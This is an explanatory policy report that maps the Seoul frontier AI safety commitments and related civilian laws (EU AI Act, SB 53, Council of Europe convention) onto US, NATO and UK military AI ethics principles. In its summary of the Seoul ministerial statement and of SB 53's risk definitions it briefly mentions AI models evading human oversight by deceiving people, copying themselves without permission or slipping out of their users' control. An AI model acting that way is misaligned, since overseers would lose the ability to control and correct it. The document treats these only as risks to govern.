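# How frontier AI safety commitments map onto military AI ethics principles

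## The two sets of promises and where they came from

Frontier AI safety commitments are voluntary promises by governments and AI companies to look for and control severe risks in the most capable AI models. Military AI ethics principles are short lists of requirements that defence ministries and NATO have adopted for their own use of AI. The civilian commitments date from a summit in Britain in November 2023. The defence principles are older. The US Department of Defense, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War, adopted its list in February 2020. Companies that made the civilian promises now also sell models to armed forces, so a single model can fall under both sets of promises.

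### The summit declarations

Britain convened the Bletchley Park summit of 1–2 November 2023 to identify "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Ukraine. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

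The meaning of "frontier AI" changed between summits. At Bletchley it covered highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones in existence, and also "relevant specific narrow AI" with harmful capabilities at that level. Six months later, in Seoul, the definition kept the general-purpose models and dropped the narrow ones. A program that only spots vehicles in drone footage could conceivably have counted as frontier AI under the Bletchley wording, but it cannot under the Seoul wording, however dangerous it is. Both definitions are also relative, so an unchanged model can stop qualifying because somebody builds a better one.

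The governments at Bletchley worried about people deliberately misusing frontier AI models and about models acting against human intent. They singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also thought that nobody fully understood what these models could do, which made the dangers hard to predict. They resolved only to build a shared scientific picture of the risks and to write national policies that could differ from country to country, and no country took on a legal obligation. They placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the developers.

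The Seoul summit of 21–22 May 2024 produced several documents with different signatories. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces the government texts. Leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration, which is mostly about cooperation. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement, and China is on neither list.

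The ministers were more specific than anyone had been at Bletchley. They recognised that a model could pose a severe risk by meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, in time for the next summit. This was a statement of intent, with no more legal force than the Bletchley text.

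### What the companies promised in Seoul

The companies' own text matters most for a comparison with defence. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to it. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. Samsung Electronics and Naver are South Korean, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI is French and Zhipu.ai is Chinese. Zhipu.ai signed even though China's government did not sign at the summit. MLex (2025) reported four more signatories in February 2025: Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

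The eight Seoul commitments, numbered I to VIII, are voluntary and grouped under three outcomes. Each company promised to show how it was meeting them by publishing a safety framework, which describes the severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

Outcome 1 is about managing risk and contains five of the eight commitments. A company assesses the risks of a model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training (I). It sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and it monitors how close the model is to crossing them (II). It explains what safeguards will keep the model within the thresholds (III) and what it will do if the model reaches one (IV). That response depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The company commits "not to develop or deploy a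 model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring the residual risk below the threshold. It also commits to keep investing in its ability to do all this (V).

Outcome 2 is accountability. It consists only of commitment VI, under which a company gives particular people responsibility for the first five commitments and enough resources to carry them out. Outcome 3 is transparency. Under commitment VII, a company tells the public how it is implementing the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. It shares more detail with trusted bodies, such as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Under commitment VIII, it explains what part outsiders play, if any, in checking its work.

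The eight commitments leave much to each company's judgment. The company sets the thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times in the text. Still, a promise to withhold a model is stronger than anything the governments had signed.

### Paris and New Delhi

The later summits moved away from severe risk. In Paris, on 10–11 February 2025, 61 countries, including France, China, India and Japan, signed a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reports that the UK and the US refused to sign. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) classes the statement as a non-binding instrument, under the heading "Approval of an NBI".

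The New Delhi summit of February 2026 drew many more signatures, including those of the US and the UK. Counts of the endorsers vary. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on the day of release. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives a total of 91, presumably because more endorsed it later. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel, which is easier to understand given how little it required of them. Most of it is about access to AI, skills, science and energy, and the initiatives it lists are voluntary.

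Companies also made two new promises in New Delhi. One is to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026), and the other concerns languages that AI serves badly. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, noted that these commitments did not explicitly mention the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate on risk, and quoted the White House official Michael Kratsios: "We totally reject global governance of AI." The introduction to Singh, Ranjan and colleagues' *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026) describes the same change more favourably, as a broadening from existential risk to AI's practical effects. On either account, the summit promise about thresholds is still the one made in Seoul in 2024.

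### The defence principles

The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, developed the Pentagon's five principles over 15 months, consulting AI experts, officials and the public. The US Department of Defense adopted them for both combat and non-combat uses (*DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, 2020). US policy on military AI shifted in 2026 amid a dispute over supply contracts, but the 2020 list remains the model for much of what other countries wrote.

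NATO followed in October 2021 with six principles meant as a baseline for its members, though some members already had their own. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) added five more after 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts. The three lists overlap heavily.

| Subject | US (2020) | NATO (2021) | UK (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | No separate principle | Lawfulness: follow national and international law | No separate principle; the surrounding policy requires compliance |
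| Effects on people | No separate principle | No separate principle | Human-centricity: weigh the effects on everyone involved, including targets of attack |
| Who answers for the system | Responsible: staff use judgment and care and remain responsible | Responsibility and accountability: a human is clearly responsible | Responsibility: people answer for outcomes and have defined means of control |
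| Bias and harm | Equitable: take deliberate steps against unintended bias | Bias mitigation: do so in applications and data sets | Bias and harm mitigation: reduce unintended harms as well as bias |
| Understanding | Traceable: relevant staff understand the technology and can audit it | Explainability and traceability: make systems understandable and open to review | Understanding: relevant people understand the system and its outputs |
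| Reliability | Reliable: define each use and test the system within it | Reliability: define each use, then test and certify | Reliability: show that systems are reliable, robust and secure |
| Stopping a system | Governable: detect unintended behaviour and be able to switch off | Governability: the same, with suitable human-machine interaction | No separate principle |

A list with a blank cell may still include a similar requirement under another principle. The British list, for instance, has no principle of governability, but its principle of responsibility requires human control throughout a system's life.

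The fourth document is an agreement between states. The US launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in the Netherlands in February 2023, and the text in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), a database entry, dates from 9 November that year, one week after Bletchley. The endorsing states accept ten measures, which the Potomac Officers Club's *The State Department said 47 states have endorsed a declaration* describes as "non-legally binding guidelines". The measures cover much of the ground in the table:

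- compliance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict
- effective oversight of military AI
- steps to reduce unintended bias
- methods and data sources that can stand up to an audit
- training, so that personnel understand what a system can and cannot do
- explicit, well-defined uses, with testing of safety and security
- safeguards against failure, including the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences.

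The number of endorsers grew from 47 to 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and to roughly 60 by that November. The endorsers also planned three working groups, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the US. Separate summits on military AI were taking place at the same time.

### The law underneath

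None of the four defence documents is legally binding, but they rest on law that is. Three rules of that law come up constantly, and Liivoja (2025) sets them out in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, which compares the lists. Distinction means that armed forces may direct attacks only at lawful military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, and whoever plans an attack must take all feasible steps, in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to them. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

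Suppose software flags a truck beside a market as a rocket launcher. Under the principle of distinction, the commander has to establish that the truck is a military objective. If it is, proportionality still rules out the strike when the likely civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying one launcher. If the strike passes that test, precaution may require using a smaller munition or waiting until the market closes. The commander may use the software's confidence score in each of these judgments, but the score is not enough to decide any of them.

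The weapons review comes before anybody uses the weapon. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, states party to the protocol that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The UK Ministry of Defence relies on these reviews to assure the public and its allies that British weapons are lawful. It also undertakes to look out for legal issues in AI unconnected to weapons, including "back office" systems.

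Some of the principles follow the law more closely than others. The principle of understanding has legal content, because nobody can take constant care to spare civilians while using a system whose effects they do not understand. Liivoja points out, however, that a soldier has no legal duty to understand the physics of a projectile. Harm mitigation goes well beyond the law, since it covers many undesirable effects other than civilian casualties in an attack. Liivoja says that phrases about human involvement, such as "appropriate levels of judgment and care", raise as many questions as they answer. Liivoja also doubts that the word "ethical" in these titles refers to any coherent ethical theory, and finds some of the principles more prudential than ethical.

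### Different problems

Prudence suited the defence bodies, which wanted to use AI lawfully and without nasty surprises. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* introduces its five principles by citing the need to maintain a competitive advantage in AI. NATO's strategy aims, among other things, to "accelerate and mainstream AI adoption". The UK Ministry of Defence wanted an approach that would "enable – rather than constrain" new tools, although it conceded that some might prove impossible to deliver safely and responsibly. All three treat AI as a tool with a job and address how an armed force can rely on it and answer for it.

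The civilian commitments were a response to models whose abilities nobody had fully mapped. The fear was of what a model might let a stranger do, or might do unprompted, so the commitments cover thresholds and not releasing a model. The dates explain some of the difference, since the American, NATO and British principles all predate Bletchley. But NATO has since revised its strategy to take account of generative AI, and the revision restates the same six principles.

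Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, in *Taming the Killer Robot*, argue that military and civilian AI share much the same technical problems, from biased data to fatal misrecognition, and that one set of ethical principles could largely serve for both. They blame the gap between military and civilian ethics partly on episodes such as Project Maven, a Pentagon scheme for analysing drone video that Google left after its staff protested. They also blame companies' reluctance afterwards to specify when military work would be acceptable. The argument works well for the civilian systems they have in mind, such as self-driving cars and commercial drones, which have definite tasks. It is weaker for general-purpose models, because the Seoul commitments often address risks from abilities that no customer asked for.

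## Which rules reach a model used by an armed force

Most official rules for civilian AI exempt defence, but the exemptions differ in scope. Their exact wording determines whether a company that sells one model to both the public and an army still has to assess the model's risks. The Seoul commitments have no defence exemption, so they apply more widely than the laws, but they are also much easier to ignore.

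### What each clause leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as companies or governments sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries, and it applies whether or not anyone has modified the system.

The word "exclusively" raises the problem of mixed uses, which *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act addresses. (A recital helps courts interpret a law but isn't binding by itself.) A company that sells one system to both hospitals and an army must make the system comply with the Act, but the Act doesn't cover the army's own use. It also doesn't cover an army's use of a product that was purely civilian when the army bought it. If rescue workers borrow an army's image-analysis system for a week to look for flood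 victims, the Act covers that week's use, and whoever is using the system should make sure it complies.

Both the article and the recital refer to AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, and further duties for those that carry systemic risk (Schwab, Naidoo et al., *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). Since the exclusion doesn't mention models, a company that offers a model on the EU market probably keeps its model duties even if some of its customers are armies. The answer is less clear for a model built for a single ministry. On a literal reading the duties would still apply, but it would be odd to exempt a targeting system and regulate the network inside it, and Article 2(3) also preserves the member states' powers over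 national security.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) contains two exclusions. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to, and the activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. Article 3(4) excludes defence outright: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The Council of Europe's explanatory report to the final treaty (2024) confirms both exclusions and adds that international law still covers AI in national defence. Without these exclusions, the convention would have covered many defence suppliers, because it applies to private companies working under contract for a public authority.

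The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the US, the UK and the EU, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that only the EU had ratified it. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so the Act's military exclusion presumably applies there too.

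The United Nations addresses civilian and military AI in separate resolutions. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue between governments, both "limited to the non-military domain". This limit became stricter during drafting. In the second revision, "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the earlier agreement that had called for the panel. The third revision applied the phrase to the resolution itself, and the final version extended it to everything the panel and the dialogue do. Resolution 79/239, the General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers military AI from design through sale and procurement to decommissioning, but "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".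 When an army buys a civilian model, the model therefore moves from the first resolution to the second, and the panel with the mandate to assess the science can no longer consider it.

Researchers outside the UN have also excluded military AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), rates how well 24 countries are prepared for frontier AI risks. Its contributors came from dozens of companies and institutes. They call military applications "an important part of AI safety governance" but exclude them, "in keeping with" the report's research focus, so the ratings cover only preparedness for civilian AI.

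California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, works differently. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the full text. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties concern "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

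- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". This removes one source of risk from the developer's assessment, whereas the EU exclusion removes the whole system from the law. The developer should still have to assess the risk that a model slips out of its military user's control, for instance, because that would be hard to describe as anyone's lawful activity. The exclusion also covers only the American federal government, so it does not help a developer that sells to the British or Japanese defence ministry.

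Under another, potentially more important provision, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. In principle, the Pentagon and a supplier could therefore agree on terms that exempt them from part of the law, but terms that merely made compliance inconvenient would not be enough.

### Why the drafters left defence out

The EU's reason is largely that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 adds that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities, and that national security work has its own operational needs and national rules. The defence clause in the Council of Europe's convention comes from the organisation's founding statute, which excludes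 national defence from its remit. The European Commission (2025) gives the same explanation in its proposal on the convention.

California's legislators probably exempted federal activity because of the limits on a state's power, since SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it. The exemption was a late addition, which a California State Assembly committee analysis lists among the amendments to the bill.

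These reasons do not all justify an equally broad exclusion. Treaty competence explains why the EU cannot regulate the French army, but France can still do so. International humanitarian law governs how armed forces conduct attacks, and its rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution do not require a company to test a model for bioweapons knowledge before selling it. Secrecy seems the weakest ground for leaving defence out completely, because SB 53 already lets developers redact their published documents where national security requires it. A developer that does so must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the same concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

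### The Seoul commitments have no military clause

The companies that signed in Seoul promised to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly". The UK and Republic of Korea governments' text covers only frontier AI and does not distinguish between customers. Under Commitment I, companies also agreed to consider the context in which they deploy a model and its foreseeable use and misuse. On a plain reading, a signatory that supplies a frontier model to an armed force has promised to assess it, keep it within thresholds, and withhold it if safeguards cannot keep it there.

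The signatories may never have discussed military sales, so it does not follow that they decided to include them. The promise does not bind the ministry that buys the model, and it gives no one a way to enforce it. Companies can also set their thresholds around dangers that have little to do with war. The text does not forbid military work, so a company could sell a model for choosing targets and still keep all eight commitments if its assessment put the severe risks below its thresholds.

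### One model from release to weapon

Suppose a large American developer that signed the Seoul commitments trains a general-purpose model above California's computing threshold. It offers the model to the public in California and the EU.

When a model is released to the public, all the civilian rules apply to its developer. The developer has the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Under SB 53, it must publish a safety framework and a transparency report on the model, and report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The Seoul commitments also apply in full. Since no armed force is involved, the defence AI principles do not apply.

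The developer then sells the unmodified model to a defence ministry. The AI Act does not cover the ministry's use, but the developer keeps its EU model duties because the model is still on the open market. The sale counts as deployment under SB 53, which defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use or modification. The developer owes no new report, however, because it has already reported on this model. If the buyer is the Pentagon, the developer can also leave the Pentagon's lawful activities out of its risk assessment. The Seoul commitments still apply, and a conscientious signatory would revisit its assessment because the context has changed. The ministry's own AI principles now apply too, as does the 2023 Political Declaration if its government endorsed it.

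More changes when the developer adapts the model for a classified network, say by training it further on intelligence reports and loosening some of its refusals. A system built on this version is exclusively for defence, so the AI Act's rules on systems no longer apply to anyone. The status of the underlying model is unsettled, as described above. Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that a European lab that objects to a military use therefore has only its contract to rely on. SB 53 requires a new transparency report, with redactions, for a "substantially modified version", unless a federal contract strictly conflicts with publishing one.

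The Seoul commitments cover the adapted model for as long as it is frontier AI. That may not be long, because frontier AI is defined relative to the most advanced models, and a copy on a closed network can easily fall behind them while its users still rely on it. Coverage also depends on who adapts the model. The ministry's own engineers made no commitments in Seoul, and SB 53 places its duties on developers that train frontier models themselves.

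In the last stage, a contractor that may well have signed no commitments builds the model into a targeting system. Palantir, for example, has worked on the Pentagon's Project Maven and is not a Seoul signatory. The finished product probably falls outside the Seoul definition, because a system that only proposes targets is not general-purpose, though the model inside it still is. Only the original developer's promise about the model still applies. That promise covers foreseeable uses, but the developer may know little about this one.

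SB 53 adds almost nothing at this point. If a commander approves each strike, the conduct has human oversight and is not the kind the law addresses. If the weapon acts alone, a lawful killing in war is still not covered, because it would not be murder if a human did it. The federal exemption probably matters more for autonomous cyberattacks, which the definition covers whether or not they are crimes. The strongest rules at this stage are those that bind the armed force and its government. International humanitarian law governs each attack, and the system may need a weapons review before it is used.

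### Versions made for governments

A company's safety framework ought to cover the classified version of a model as well as the public one. The Seoul commitments make no exception for classified versions. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. It also makes no exception for governments.

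Whether a company's framework covers such versions depends on its wording, and neither text requires the company to mention government versions by name. The relevant parts include the definition of deployment and the explanation, which SB 53 requires, of how the company decides that it has modified a model enough to need new disclosures. If a sale to a ministry counts as deployment and the extra training counts as a substantial modification, the classified version needs its own report. Otherwise the company can rely on its assessment of the public model, even though that assessment would not have covered the loosened refusals.

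SB 53 leaves another gap for American customers because it requires frameworks to address only catastrophic risk. A framework can fully cover the Pentagon's version of a model without addressing the Pentagon's lawful uses of it.

### Dual use

The exclusions classify AI by purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Technology with both civilian and military uses is usually called "dual-use", which Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, calls "a somewhat ill-defined term" from early Cold War debates about nuclear technology. Bego describes a spectrum, with commercial cloud services that armed forces also depend on near the civilian end and targeting software for drones at the military end. Even the targeting software could be useful for monitoring remote oil and gas installations. Developers increasingly adapt commercial language models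 for military intelligence analysis, command and targeting. By some estimates, defence startups in the US and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024.

Critics of the European exclusions argue that nobody can draw the boundary reliably. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), examines the line between national security, which the Act excludes, and public security, which it covers. The Act applies if the police use a face-recognition tool to investigate a bomb threat, but probably not if an intelligence service uses the same tool on the same threat. The article also argues that the exception contravenes earlier EU case law, so a court could still narrow it. ECNL, a civil society group, fears that developers could "recycle" systems banned under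 the Act by declaring them solely for national security. It proposes having no blanket exemptions and requiring risk assessments before anyone deploys such systems. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) makes a similar complaint about the convention and argues that the uncertainty is worse because private companies do so much of the work.

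According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the national security exception applies only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security, so a dual-use system remains covered whenever someone uses it for anything else. This is legally sound, but in practice those claiming the exception are best placed to know which uses relate to national security.

Rules that apply to the model itself avoid much of the difficulty, because every system built on a model inherits the capabilities it gained in training. If a developer has to test a model for bioweapons knowledge before release, the results apply equally to the army's copy, at least until someone retrains it. But such rules are rare. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and outside the EU they found no binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated.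 When a defence ministry in one of those 19 jurisdictions buys a model, domestic law imposes no such duty on the developer, with or without a military exclusion.

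## Clause by clause: what matches and what has no counterpart

Hardly any of the Seoul commitments match a defence AI principle word for word, because the commitments are promises about a model's dangers and the principles are rules for using AI properly. It is more useful to work out how much of each commitment a defence ministry would already meet by following its own principles. The table below grades each pair on that basis:

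- Close match: a ministry that follows its principles does most of what the commitment requires.
- Partial match: it does some of this, or something similar for another purpose or at another stage.
- No counterpart: its principles require nothing of the kind.

The grades cover the whole document that contains each list. These documents are Britain's 2022 policy statement, NATO's 2021 strategy, and a US memorandum in which the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the five principles and ordered work on implementing them. The British document is by far the longest, so it has more chances to match.

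| Seoul commitment | US | UK | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks across the lifecycle | Partial: the Pentagon tests systems throughout their lives, but only within their defined uses. | Partial: the ministry assesses all effects on people, but the text omits deliberate misuse. | Partial: NATO assesses risks before deployment, but the text omits deliberate misuse. |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No counterpart: no principle sets a level of intolerable risk. | Partial: the ministry sets thresholds for performance, but not for danger. | No counterpart: no principle sets a level of intolerable risk. |
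| III. Explain the safeguards that keep risk below the thresholds | Partial: engineers build in safeguards, but with no threshold to meet. | Partial: managers must reduce unintended harm, but with no threshold to meet. | Partial: allies build in safeguards and guard against sabotage, but with no threshold to meet. |
| IV. Do not develop or deploy a model if the risk stays too high | Partial: staff must be able to switch off a fielded system. | Partial: an official should refuse a system that nobody can adequately control, but its development may continue. | Partial: staff must be able to switch off a fielded system. |
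| V. Keep investing in risk management | Partial: the memorandum orders training and better testing, mostly with one-off deadlines. | Partial: the ministry regularly reviews performance limits, but makes no promise about investment. | Partial: test centres will develop best practice, but allies make no promise about investment. |
| VI. Assign responsibility and resources | Close: staff remain responsible, and the memorandum gives particular offices the work. | Close: somebody must be responsible for each part of a system throughout its life. | Partial: a human must clearly be responsible, but the text assigns no roles or resources. |
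| VII. Be open with the public and share more with trusted bodies | Partial: relevant staff can audit systems, but the principle omits the public. | Close: the ministry will be as open as national security allows. | Partial: systems must be open to official review, but the principle omits the public. |
| VIII. Explain what part outsiders play in checking | No counterpart: the memorandum seeks outside collaboration, but gives outsiders no part in checking. | Partial: the ministry explains what its outside ethics advisers do, but they do not check systems. | No counterpart: the strategy plans talks with companies, but gives outsiders no part in checking. |

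Only three of the 24 pairs match closely, and two of those concern responsibility. Seventeen match partially, and these vary widely. For commitment I, the American match and much of NATO's come from the principle of reliability. The British match comes mostly from human-centricity, which is broader because it covers every effect on people. Unlike commitment I, none of the three documents calls for the user of a system to consider its foreseeable misuse. For example, a ministry could thoroughly test an assistant that plans fuel deliveries without finding out that it also gives good advice on making nerve agents.

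The British grade for thresholds is the most debatable. A rule that software must recognise 99% of ambulances sets a threshold for performance. A threshold in the Seoul sense is the point at which a model is too dangerous to release, even if it performs perfectly. A stricter reader could fairly grade this as no counterpart.

Commitment IV applies before release, whereas governability means being able to switch off a system already in the field. Britain has no governability principle but comes a little closer to the commitment. Its "duty holders", the officials who manage activities that could put lives at risk, should not accept a system unless they can control it in proportion to its risks. That prevents deployment but not development, whereas the companies promised not to develop the model at all in an extreme case. The UK Ministry of Defence prefers exploring ambitious options to rejecting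 ideas "when they are still on the drawing board".

The standing of the principles in the American column has become uncertain. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) told its leaders that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". It ordered its digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum, and it created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The five principles are department policy, so the board could presumably waive them, but the memorandum neither repeals nor mentions them. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, still describes "Responsible AI" as the Pentagon's way of implementing its ethical principles.

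### What the Seoul text lacks

Several defence principles have no equivalent in the Seoul commitments. The commitments do not require companies to follow the law of war, and they do not mention human judgement over the use of force. They do not mention bias either, although the companies did promise to prioritise research on "societal risks", which could include it.

The American and NATO principles also require "explicit, well-defined uses", which is hard to apply to frontier AI because the Seoul text defines it by its ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. The companies promised only to report where use of a model is appropriate or inappropriate. A ministry can get around the problem by defining a use for each system it builds on a model, and GAO found that the Pentagon had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026. It's harder to define the use when staff get the model itself and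 choose what to do with it. The January 2026 memorandum set out to give leading American models to three million military and civilian personnel.

### Whether commitment II brings in the Geneva Conventions

Commitment II might still bring in the law of war, because under it the companies' thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". All the signatories' home governments are party to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified.

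However, the phrase applies only to thresholds, so a company that sells a model for choosing targets has not promised that anyone will use it lawfully. It is also hard to see how a threshold would align with the Conventions, which mostly govern how states treat the wounded, prisoners and civilians, and do not limit how capable a machine may be. The treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons fit much better, because the severe risks that the ministers named in Seoul include helping someone make such weapons.

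The more relevant rules, on distinction, proportionality, precaution and weapons review, are in a different treaty, Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the US has never ratified. Most of the commitments' original signatories are American, so their home government is not party to that agreement. The US accepts some of the Protocol's rules as customary law, but customary law is not an agreement. France and Canada, the home countries of Mistral AI and Cohere, have both ratified the Protocol.

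The "relevant" agreements could reasonably include the Geneva Conventions. The first article of all four requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for them, and Liivoja suggests that even governability could derive from this general duty. A threshold that allowed a model likely to help its users commit war crimes would be hard to reconcile with that duty. A conscientious company could therefore write a threshold for such help and cite the Conventions. But the commitment doesn't require this, because it doesn't define which agreements are "relevant".

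### Who is responsible

The British principle of responsibility goes further in some ways than commitment VI. The ministry must define who is responsible for each element of a system, and who owns the risk, from development to decommissioning. This includes systems that combine parts from several suppliers or that the ministry redeploys in a new setting. Each of its main budget-holding organisations has an officer accountable for AI ethics. The American principle requires only that staff use judgement and care and remain responsible, so on its own it would be a partial match. The 2021 memorandum makes the match close, because it put one office in charge of coordination and set up a council drawn from across the department.

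Still, the companies and the ministries assign responsibility for different things. A company keeps commitment VI by having the right people run the right process, while the British principle makes people answer for outcomes. A company could therefore fully keep commitment VI and have nobody who would answer for an unlawful strike that its model helped to plan. Liivoja distinguishes accountability, being made to explain and justify one's conduct, from responsibility, being open to blame for it. Liivoja also warns that the principles oversimplify the law, which has complicated tests for when a person or a commander is criminally responsible.

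The Pentagon's office for overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). GAO recommended that the department address the staffing problem and define roles, responsibilities and how often to meet for the forum meant to resolve such issues. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reported that officials conceded some AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's guidelines. Because the Seoul text mentions resources and the American principles don't, the staffing shortfall would count as a failure under the companies' commitment but not under the Pentagon's own list.

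The January 2026 memorandum assigns responsibility for deploying AI quickly. Each of its seven main projects has a single accountable leader who must show progress every month, using measures of how fast the project deploys AI.

Britain's defence ministry leaves individual staff to check AI-generated information, which is a clear rule in a sense, but it doesn't centrally track the use of AI in policy documents, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). The British principles apply to office work as well as combat, but the officer accountable for AI ethics can hardly answer for uses that nobody has recorded.

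It can also be unclear whether the company or the ministry is responsible. *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (Khotcholava, 2026) points out that companies make the choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it, and argues that states need a shared framework for how industry should behave. Singapore's principles make both developers and users responsible for a system's outcomes, and the British text accepts that responsibility may extend to suppliers. Commitment VI, however, covers only the company's internal arrangements. If a ministry retrains a model on its own intelligence reports and the model starts to confuse two similar vehicles, the company can blame the retraining and the ministry can blame the original design, even though each may have assigned every role that its own document requires.

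### Bias

All three defence lists require steps against unintended bias. The word "unintended" is needed because a system that tells soldiers from civilians is supposed to treat people differently. Bias is a problem when the system does so for the wrong reasons, for example if it mistakes farmers for fighters more often in regions where it had little training data.

The allies don't all mean the same thing by bias. NATO wants to minimise bias based on traits such as gender and ethnicity, and a NATO briefing presents bias mitigation as a way to bring a gender perspective into AI design. The UK Ministry of Defence is particularly concerned about discriminatory outcomes from skewed data, and ties the principle to its diversity and inclusion strategies. By contrast, in its January 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon says that diversity, equity and inclusion have "no place" in the department, bars models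 with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and orders benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying AI.

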